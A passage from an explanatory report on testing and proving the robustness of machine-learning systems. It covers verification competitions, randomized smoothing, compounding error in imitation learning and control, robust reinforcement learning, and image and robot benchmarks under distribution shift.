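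The shares also depend on the choice of queries. The transformer set leaves out the images that a basic method could verify and most of those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the 62.5% is a share of fairly difficult cases. These transformers were also simplified to make verification feasible. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so the proofs concern much weaker models than the ones people use.

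A query also counts as solved if the answer is that the network violates the required property. In a set of 45 queries about German traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 43, each time by finding a small change to the pixels that broke the property.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. One benchmark set, ReluSplitter, comes from a program that rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more units that can switch on and off within the set of inputs. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of this benchmark set.

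*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July 2026 with 13 verifiers and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. A new query format also allows properties that compare several runs of a network or several networks, for example that raising a certain input always raises the output.

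### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers can have bugs, so the 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of queries in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another verifier, CORA, wrongly reported 18.

Rounding makes such errors harder to judge. A proof usually treats numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them after each step, and different machines can round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the small images with 100 classes, a verifier called NNV came first under the exact check, with 190 of 200 queries solved and no errors. With the tolerance,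 19 of its 190 proofs counted as wrong and it came last.

For 2026, the organizers decided that a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if it breaks the property exactly in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle borderline cases, because the reference calculation also rounds. A user who wants a proof to hold on a particular device can reduce this problem by requiring a safety margin larger than the possible rounding error. Researchers are also developing verifiers that write out their proofs for a separate, simpler program to check.

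### Randomized smoothing

For networks that are too large for exact verification, there is a method that treats the network as a black box. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the label that comes up most often. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if p is above ½, this label stays the most common for every image within a distance of

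R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The reason is that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the share of copies with a given label can't change abruptly. If the image moves by a distance r, the probability p can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches ½ when r equals R. None of this depends on how the network works inside.

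Nobody knows p exactly, so one has to estimate it. Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get a label chosen beforehand. If p were below 0.993, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. One can therefore be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, and that R is at least 0.25 · 2.46, or about 0.61.

The guarantee is probabilistic, since an unlucky sample may give too large a radius in up to 0.1% of cases. It applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer for a single image. The vote takes 1,000 runs instead of one, and the network must recognize noisy images. More noise allows a larger radius for the same p but usually makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p.

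### Do the proofs cover real changes?

The distance of 0.61 combines the changes to all pixel values. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a lamp brightens all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of 0.61/√3,072, or about 0.011, in each value, which is roughly 1% of the range from black to white. The competition's queries for vision transformers allow an even smaller change of 1/255 per value, and many natural changes are far larger than either limit.

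One can also define the set of inputs by a physical change. In MetaRoom, a set of competition problems, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, and the network must still recognize an object. PyRAT solved all 100 queries and proved the property in 97. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, so we can infer little from these results about a robot whose camera has been knocked out of place.

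Proofs about real conditions are easier to state when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe the situation of the aircraft, so a query can cover a whole range of flight situations at once. Another set, proposed by the aerospace company Collins, concerns networks that predict the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of its queries let readings vary by up to 40%, and others require a prediction within a certain range whenever the inputs are within certain ranges. Six verifiers solved all 62 of these queries, and 39 of the properties were true. Such properties can cover part of a system's domain of use. (If a network controls a machine, its outputs also change its later inputs, which these queries don't take into account.)

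Images usually have no such description. For example, nobody can write a short formula for all the pictures that show the same street in different amounts of snow.

### Verifying against a learned model of a shift

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a second network describe the change. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of images that show the same thing before and after the change, such as a photograph with and without fog.
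2. Train a generator, a network G(x, z) that turns an original image x into a changed one. The numbers z control how the change looks.
3. Connect the generator to the classifier, so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second.
4. Keep x fixed and ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every z within a distance δ of the typical change.

The set of inputs is now a small range of z, although the pictures it produces may differ from the original in every pixel.

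The generator complicates verification because its last layer contains S-shaped functions, one for each pixel value, which are not piecewise linear. The researchers therefore enclose each function between two lines and run the verifier on this approximation. A proof for the approximation also holds for the real networks. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, they check whether it is also a counterexample for the real networks. If it isn't, they tighten the bounds around that point and try again.

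They tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, using for each change the first 100 images that the classifier got right. The table gives the number of images for which the verifier found a proof within 20 minutes:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
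| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For slanted digits, doubling the range reduced the number of proofs from 76 to 4. Developers can treat such a drop as a warning of a weakness, but some queries ran out of time, so a missing proof does not always mean that the classifier failed.

The ranges are also narrower than they may seem. δ is the distance from the typical change for that image, measured in standard deviations of the generator's variation. If z were a single normally distributed number, a range of 0.1 standard deviations on either side would contain about 8% of the changes, and a range of 0.5 about 38%. With more numbers in z, the shares are smaller.

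Wu and colleagues also compared classifiers trained in different ways on slanted digits. Two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on images from the generator, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier found proofs for 37.0% of the tested images with the first and 73.8% with the second. Average accuracy on changed images therefore can't reliably replace a proof about each image's whole range of changes.

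Verifiers have since become better at such queries. The 2025 competition included 72 about slanted digits, again with a generator in front of the classifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all of them, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. The approach also works for some camera images. In another set of queries, a generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, so the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Six verifiers solved all 60 queries about the network that steers the aircraft.

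Every such proof depends on the generator. If it never produces the glare of headlights in fog, the proof doesn't cover that glare, however common it is on real roads. Theorems show that, under favourable conditions, a trained generator comes close to most real examples of a change. But a classifier could still fail on a real image that differs slightly from every generated one. Wu and colleagues accept that the conditions may not hold in practice, and recommend that people inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples. A counterexample may be an unrealistic image, in which case the generator needs more work, or a realistic one that the classifier gets wrong.

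The "real-world" shifts in their experiments were artificial, since a program had added the fog and slanted the digits. This made it easy to produce matching pairs. For real changes, someone has to photograph the same street at different times of day or in different weather, which can be expensive. For a change that nobody has seen yet, there are no pairs for a generator to learn from.

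## What happens when a system's outputs change its later inputs?

A verification query fixes the set of inputs in advance. This suits a program that reads mammograms, because its score for one woman does not affect the next woman's image. But a program that steers a car affects its own later inputs. If it steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera picture shows the road from further left. The same is true of robots, and of software agents that carry out a task in many steps. For these systems the distribution in use, Q, depends on the model, so a small error can lead to states that never occurred in training, even if nothing else has changed.

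### Feedback in a linear and a nonlinear system

Let x be a deviation from the target, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose each step halves the deviation but adds an error e of at most 0.1 in either direction:

x(next) = 0.5 · x + e

After t steps from a start at x₀, the deviation is at most

0.5ᵗ · |x₀| + 0.1 · (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5ᵗ · |x₀| + 0.2

Ten steps after a start at 10, this is 0.21. Wherever it starts, the deviation settles to within 0.2 of zero, so the errors do not build up. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.5, a deviation of 0.001 would grow to about 14 in 100 steps, even without further errors. A test with a small deviation would reveal this growth, because in a linear system the factor is the same everywhere.

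Now add a cubic term and leave out the errors for the moment:

x(next) = 0.5 · x + x³

Near zero, this system looks just as safe. From 0.1 it moves to 0.051, compared with 0.05 for the linear system. Further out, it depends on the start:

| Step | Start at 0.70 | Start at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.15 | about 53,000 |

The boundary lies where a step leaves x unchanged, so that 0.5x + x³ = x. This gives x = √0.5, or about 0.707.

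Errors make the safe range smaller. If each step can add an error of up to 0.1, a run of errors in the same direction can make the system diverge when it starts beyond about 0.57. If each step can add up to 0.14, the system can diverge even when it starts at 0. In the linear system, raising the maximum error from 0.1 to 0.14 would only widen the final range from 0.2 to 0.28.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

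In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The model, called a policy, gives an action for each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary training on pairs of states and expert actions. Test data that also come from the expert contain few pictures of a car that has drifted to the edge of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with an average probability of ε in the states that the expert visits. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, then

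expected total cost ≤ expert's expected total cost + T² · ε

Suppose a policy takes T = 100 steps and has an average error rate of ε = 0.001 on the expert's path. It stays on that path until its first mistake, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most 100 · 0.001 = 0.1. After it leaves, its accuracy is unknown, and it may make up to 100 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 0.1 · 100 = 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

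*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which this growth occurs. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With the same T and ε, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average.

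Their own method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data from the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy carry out the task, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

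At the end, one keeps the policy that does best on validation data. The guarantee is that at least one of the policies satisfies

expected total cost ≤ expert's expected total cost + u · T · ε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the average loss of the best single policy on all the states visited in the process, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If u is 2 and ε′ is 0.001, the middle term is 0.2 for 100 steps. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

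The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u · T, unlimited data in each round, and a bounded loss with a single, sufficiently curved minimum. (A version for limited data requires more rounds.) The usual loss of a neural network, as a function of its weights, doesn't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to such networks.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the car no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the recordings had no examples of getting unstuck.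 The policies in both games were linear models, so errors can compound even when the policy is linear.

The effect was much weaker in a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter. DAgger raised the share of correct letters only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous prediction was a small part of the input, and a wrong letter did not change the image of the next one.

### Continuous actions

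The quadratic bound counts every action as right or wrong. This works for pressing a button, but a learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. This makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless, however close the angles are.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small differences can grow exponentially in this case. Their main theorem applies even under conditions that seem favourable:

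- The expert's policy and the system are smooth and have no randomness.
- The effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.
- The learner has only recordings of the expert. It does not know how the system responds to actions, and it can neither experiment nor ask for more data.
- The learned policy is "simple": its action is a smooth function of the current state, apart from random noise that has the same distribution in every state.

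There are families of tasks in which a learner imitating an expert can achieve a small error on the states the expert visits. But for every method that produces simple policies, some task in the family has an error in use that is larger by a factor of the order of 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

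The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the recordings. In one version, a policy that copies the expert's visible behaviour multiplies any sideways displacement at each step by

1.5 + a, in the first system  
a − 0.875, in the second system

where a is the policy's response to the displacement. The expert uses a = −1.5 in the first system and a = 0.875 in the second, which removes the displacement in one step. But the recordings contain no sideways displacements, so the learner can't tell which response is right. Using −1.5 in the second system multiplies the displacement by −2.375. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives a factor of about 1.19 in size in both systems, so an error grows 31-fold in 20 steps.

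Both of these systems are linear, but the proof also uses nonlinearity. From enough noiseless recordings, a learner can copy a linear expert exactly, which leaves no error to amplify. The researchers therefore add a nonlinear part that the learner can only approximate.

The result is worse if the system is unstable without control, because errors can then grow like 2ᴴ, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. The proof applies only to systems with enough state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

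Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult tasks. As behaviour cloning continued, the policy's loss on expert data not used for training fell while its error in use rose, so test loss would have been a poor basis for choosing a policy.

The theorem leaves several ways out. If the expert's own states are spread out widely and smoothly enough, and the expert can recover from disturbances, behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices in robotics can also prevent it:

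- **Action chunking:** the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. This works if the system is stable without control, as when a robot arm already has a low-level controller that moves it to any requested position. Less frequent feedback then gives the policy fewer chances to amplify its own errors.
- **Noise injection:** the researchers add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's response to them. This also works for systems that only the expert's control keeps stable.

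Neither practice needs an expert who is available after the recordings, as DAgger does.

### Language models and their own mistakes

Language-model agents also read their own earlier outputs. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, an agent would complete 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes this formula as a useful starting point but not a confirmed law.

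Experiments show that the steps are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put different numbers of mistakes into a model's record of its earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free record, apparently because the record grew longer. Larger models lost less accuracy as the record grew, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

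However, not every kind of error grows. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured how Qwen3 models performed on each of three parts of a repetitive task. The models failed to recognize duplicates more often as the task went on, but they made no mistakes in keeping a running count.

### Lyapunov functions

For some controllers, we can prove that errors shrink towards zero. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to each state x, rather like an energy. V must be 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and within some region it must fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If that region consists of all states with V(x) at most c, a system that starts inside it can't leave, because V would have to rise, and it approaches the target as V shrinks towards 0.

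For the cubic system above, V(x) = x² is enough:

V(next) = (0.5x + x³)² = V(x) · (0.5 + x²)²

The factor (0.5 + x²)² is below 1 exactly when |x| is below 0.707. For starting points between −0.7 and 0.7, it is at most about 0.98, so V falls by about 2% or more at every step. This bound covers infinitely many starting points and any number of steps. In the linear system without errors, V falls by 75% at every step from every starting point.

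A system's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it returns to its target. A proof based on a Lyapunov function usually covers only part of this region. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, an automatic solver proved that a neural controller would hold an iron ball at a set height from one region of starting states, but further calculations indicated that the controller also worked from states outside that region.

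For a stable linear system, one can calculate a suitable V directly. There is no such general method for nonlinear systems, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as V and then check it with a solver or verifier. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines a quadratic function with a network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and V together, using networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. Its method can also extend the proved region without retraining, but applying it to systems with more state variables remains future work.

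Such a proof holds only for the system as it is described. Ladner and colleagues include queries about the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In these queries, a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion to make verification easier. A proof then applies to the drone as the network models it, and the real drone may respond differently.

### What the 2026 competition could prove

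A less ambitious aim is to prove that a system behaves correctly for a limited time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four programs attempted such proofs for 12 tasks with neural controllers. A program starts with a set of possible states. It calculates a set that contains every action the network could output, then a set that contains every state that could follow, and repeats this until it has covered the whole period.

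These sets are usually too large, and the excess can compound as a controller's errors can. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the controller chooses u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves at each step. Interval arithmetic, which ignores how u depends on x, gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After ten steps, the calculated range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. The competing programs therefore track such dependencies, at least approximately.

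The results ranged from quick proofs to failure:

| Task | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds while the car in front slows down | All four programs proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Drone with 12 state variables | reach a set altitude within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Simple aircraft model | stay within limits for 2 seconds | Three programs found a violation |
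| Pole on a moving cart | be balanced from second 8 to second 10 | CORA proved it, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds | No proof for the full starting range |

In the docking task, simulations suggested that the controller met the requirement, but the calculated sets grew too large to prove it. JuliaReach proved it only for a range of starting speeds half as wide. The networks in the competition are also small, with no more than 1,000 neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

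Some proofs depended on details outside the network. Three programs proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement if it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, two programs proved that, for one starting rate of descent, the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. For the same starting rate, they found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

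The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the controller trained on sets.

### Robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the policy for changed conditions. The classical version specifies a set of ways the environment might respond to actions, then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst of them.

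Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared such methods under 273 changes to simulated tasks, such as walking, driving and moving objects. The changes cover six sources of shift:

- **dynamics**, such as friction, gravity or an external push;
- **observations**, such as sensor noise;
- **actions**, such as a motor that does not carry out a command exactly;
- **rewards or safety costs**, such as noisy feedback during training;
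- **latency**, meaning delays in sensing or acting;
- **semantics**, such as different lighting or a goal in a new place.

In the main comparison, 14 robust methods scored higher on average than six standard ones at all four levels of shift severity. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Both groups scored lower as the shifts grew.

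Part of this lead comes from the standard algorithms that the robust methods build on. For instance, methods that learn from a fixed dataset with a generative model of the system scored 9.8 points above the average standard method, but only 2.5 points above their own base algorithm, and the uncertainty range for the 2.5-point difference includes 0.

Robustness sometimes carried over from one source of shift to another. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the task, ATLA-SA, which trains against disturbed observations, did best under shifts in both observations and actions. It also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for its base algorithm, which may explain some of its success. DR-SAC, which trains with randomly varied physics, led for shifts in dynamics and for delays in carrying out actions. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method was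 designed for does not reliably predict where it will do best, and the ranking also changed with the task.

Delays show how much the task matters. Suppose a controller subtracts the whole deviation it measures. With an up-to-date measurement, a deviation of 1 disappears in one step. If the measurement is two steps old, then

x(next) = x − (x two steps earlier)

and a deviation that has been 1 for three steps continues as 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, with ever larger swings. In the benchmark, delays cost a hopping robot about two-thirds of its score, because a late correction makes it fall over. For a robot arm that pushes an object, moving the goal did more damage than a delay.

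Several shifts at once hurt performance more than any one of them did. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL (the strongest method that learns from fixed data) under combined shifts on the hopping and pushing tasks. Both scored less than half of what they normally do.

A policy can also score highly while behaving unsafely. Two policies for opening a drawer both scored 99.6% on performance under changed physics. The one trained with varied physics alone exceeded the limit for strain on the robot's joints in every attempt, while the one whose training also penalized uncertain safety outcomes stayed within it in 84% of attempts.

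## How is robustness tested?

Proving that a system is robust requires a precise description of the system and the conditions it may meet. Without that description, developers have to test. They change the conditions, measure performance again, and use the results to infer how the system will perform in cases they haven't tested.

### The ISO/IEC process

ISO/IEC's 2021 report describes a typical workflow for such an assessment, and the 2025 draft from ISO/IEC adds detailed requirements. Together they amount to five steps:

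1. Describe the domain of use and the changes that the system should withstand, including how strong they may be.
2. Choose the measures of performance and the thresholds for passing, and justify them in writing.
3. Find or make test data that represent the domain and each change, and keep them as independent of the training data as is practical.
4. Measure the effect of each change alone where possible, then test meaningful combinations.
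5. Compare the results with the thresholds and decide. If the system fails, go back to whichever step needs revision.

A developer can list the changes to test by dividing the domain into categories, such as weather, light and road conditions for a car's surroundings. The alternative is to start from failures in the field, which can reveal changes nobody had thought of, but only after something has gone wrong.

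The thresholds have to be set before the test. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and pick a threshold the system meets. Step 5 still leaves some room for this, because a revision may include new measures, but the written justifications at least make it visible.

Besides limiting the drop in performance, the draft limits the share of individual tests that can fail. For example, a tester might swap two neighbouring letters in each of 1,000 messages and count how often a program then sorts the message differently. If this happens 12 times (1.2%) and the threshold is 2%, the program passes. The test is easier to run because the tester doesn't need to know the right answers, but a program that sorts every message wrongly would also pass if it gave the same wrong answer before and after the swap.

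Test data can consist of pairs that differ only in the change of interest, such as the same sentence with and without background noise, or of two separate sets, one for normal and one for changed conditions. Separate sets are easier to collect, but they may differ in other ways too. In St. Gallen, different women had mammograms on the Siemens and Philips machines, so the comparison alone could not show how much of the gap came from the machines.

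Testers have to judge for themselves which combinations are meaningful, since the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. The draft also recommends reassessing a network when it moves to different hardware, because the precision of its internal numbers may change.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The 2021 report sorts the available methods into three families:

| Family | Method | Question about a change in conditions |
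|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure performance on specified datasets | How much does the measured performance change? |
| Formal | Prove a property mathematically | Do the new conditions still belong to the set that the proof covers? |
| Empirical | Observe the system in use and ask experts to judge it | Does it still behave acceptably in this other scenario? |

Other people can repeat a statistical test on the same data and should get the same result. Empirical methods include field trials, in which a system runs in the kind of situation it is meant for. They depend partly on judgement and are harder to repeat, but they can expose problems that are absent from stored data, as happened when Google's mammography system ran at two London screening services. Only formal methods, which include the verifiers described above, can cover every input in a set.

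In its 2021 report, ISO/IEC advises evaluators to combine these methods, since each assesses only part of a system's robustness. It also warns that tests are unlikely to include enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything about performance.

### Corrupted images

Much of the early research used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Models had to be trained on ordinary photographs, without these corruptions.

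Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels

The mean corruption error is the average corruption error over all 15 corruptions. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean images wrong, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at the five levels of fog. A newer model gets 10% of clean images wrong, and 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% in fog. The newer model's corruption error for fog is 200/350, or 57%. But fog raises both models' error rates by the same 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, so the newer model's relative corruption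 error is 100%, which means its advantage in fog comes entirely from its lower error rate on clean images.

In the original results, ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. By the relative measure, robustness had hardly changed between the two generations of networks.

Scores on ImageNet-C have since risen so far that they are a poor measure of how models handle unfamiliar conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that newer models learn from huge collections of web images, where blur, noise and compression are common, so these corruptions are in-distribution for them. On a version of the test with 16 broad classes, scores had levelled off and no longer separated the models well.

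The replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people, showing the people each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three, including the stickers. A few years earlier, people had been much better than models at recognizing distorted images.

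### Newly collected images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps used to make the original as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. Classifiers were still roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, with one of the best models falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

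The drop in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. Newer models generally lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if developers had spent years adjusting their models to the original test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so a seemingly minor decision about which photographs to keep could change the score by ten points.

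### New places, later years and the worst group

Medical and scientific datasets often record where and when each case arose, so testers can hold out a whole hospital, region or period for testing. WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, uses this design. In one of its tasks, a model learns to recognize tumours in images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another. Wild-Time, from 2022, trains models on earlier years and tests them on later ones. In both, models trained with ordinary methods generally did worse on the held-out data than on data like their training data. The tumour detector described earlier had a similar drop in performance at a fourth hospital.

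These shifts are real, which is a clear advantage over artificial fog. However, ten thousand images from one new hospital are still a sample of only one hospital, so they show precisely how well the model works there but very little about how much its performance varies between hospitals. Likewise, a test on past years shows only the effect of changes that have already happened.

If a dataset records which group each case belongs to, testers can also report worst-group accuracy, introduced earlier. But this measure can miss failures if the groups are poorly chosen. If the only groups are "men" and "women", for example, it won't reveal that a model does equally well on both but fails on elderly women with a particular type of scanner.

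Small groups also make the measure unreliable. The 65.7% of cancers that the program flagged on Philips machines was 23 out of 35, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 79%. Choosing the minimum also makes the result look worse than it is. If a model is 90% accurate in each of ten groups, with 100 test cases per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 85% by chance alone.

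### A robot test with 42 kinds of change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. It tests 17 policies, which receive camera images and a written instruction, such as to put the cream cheese in the basket. The researchers first tested the policies on eight tasks under normal conditions. They then introduced 22 changes before the robot started and 20 while it was working. The changes included moved objects, clutter, different lighting, camera faults, delays, a displaced robot joint and reworded instructions. People reviewed every altered task in six rounds to check that it was still possible.

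The table gives average success rates:

| Policy | Normal conditions | Change before the task | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
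| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| UniVLA | 92.1% | 52.9% | 61.0% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 89.2% | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| π0-FAST | 80.4% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

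On average, the success rate fell by 32.1 percentage points when the change came before the task and by 26.5 when it came during the task. Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, which were designed for robustness, were not notably more robust than the others.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. With a fixed delay or an altered control rate, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of attempts, while LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7%. The timing of a change also mattered. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when an object's target location had already changed before the task began, but in only 29.2% when it changed during the task. When the camera was moved, LingBot-VA did worse if the move came before the task (6.3%) than during it (60.8%).

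Most policies still performed well when the instructions were reworded. This may be because they did not use the instructions, since the researchers also saw policies make nearly the same movements when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols. Some policies also reached for the usual place after the object had moved, or made grasping movements when the object was no longer there.

Five of the policies were also tested with several changes at once. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of attempts when the destination moved and in 65.3% when the object dropped out of the gripper. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 50% of attempts with both (0.769 · 0.653), but it succeeded in 22.9%.

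Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of attempts when the shapes of object and container left a different amount of clearance, in 99.2% when an object had a new colour, and in only 12.9% with both changes. All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% with both changes, although they differed a good deal in other conditions. This result is hard to interpret. One success in eight is 12.5%, so perhaps seven of the eight tasks had become nearly impossible for some reason to do with the set-up. Other combinations did little harm. The five policies succeeded in 73.8% to 82.5% of attempts with an object of a different size on a table with a new texture.

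### Easy questions, asked again and again

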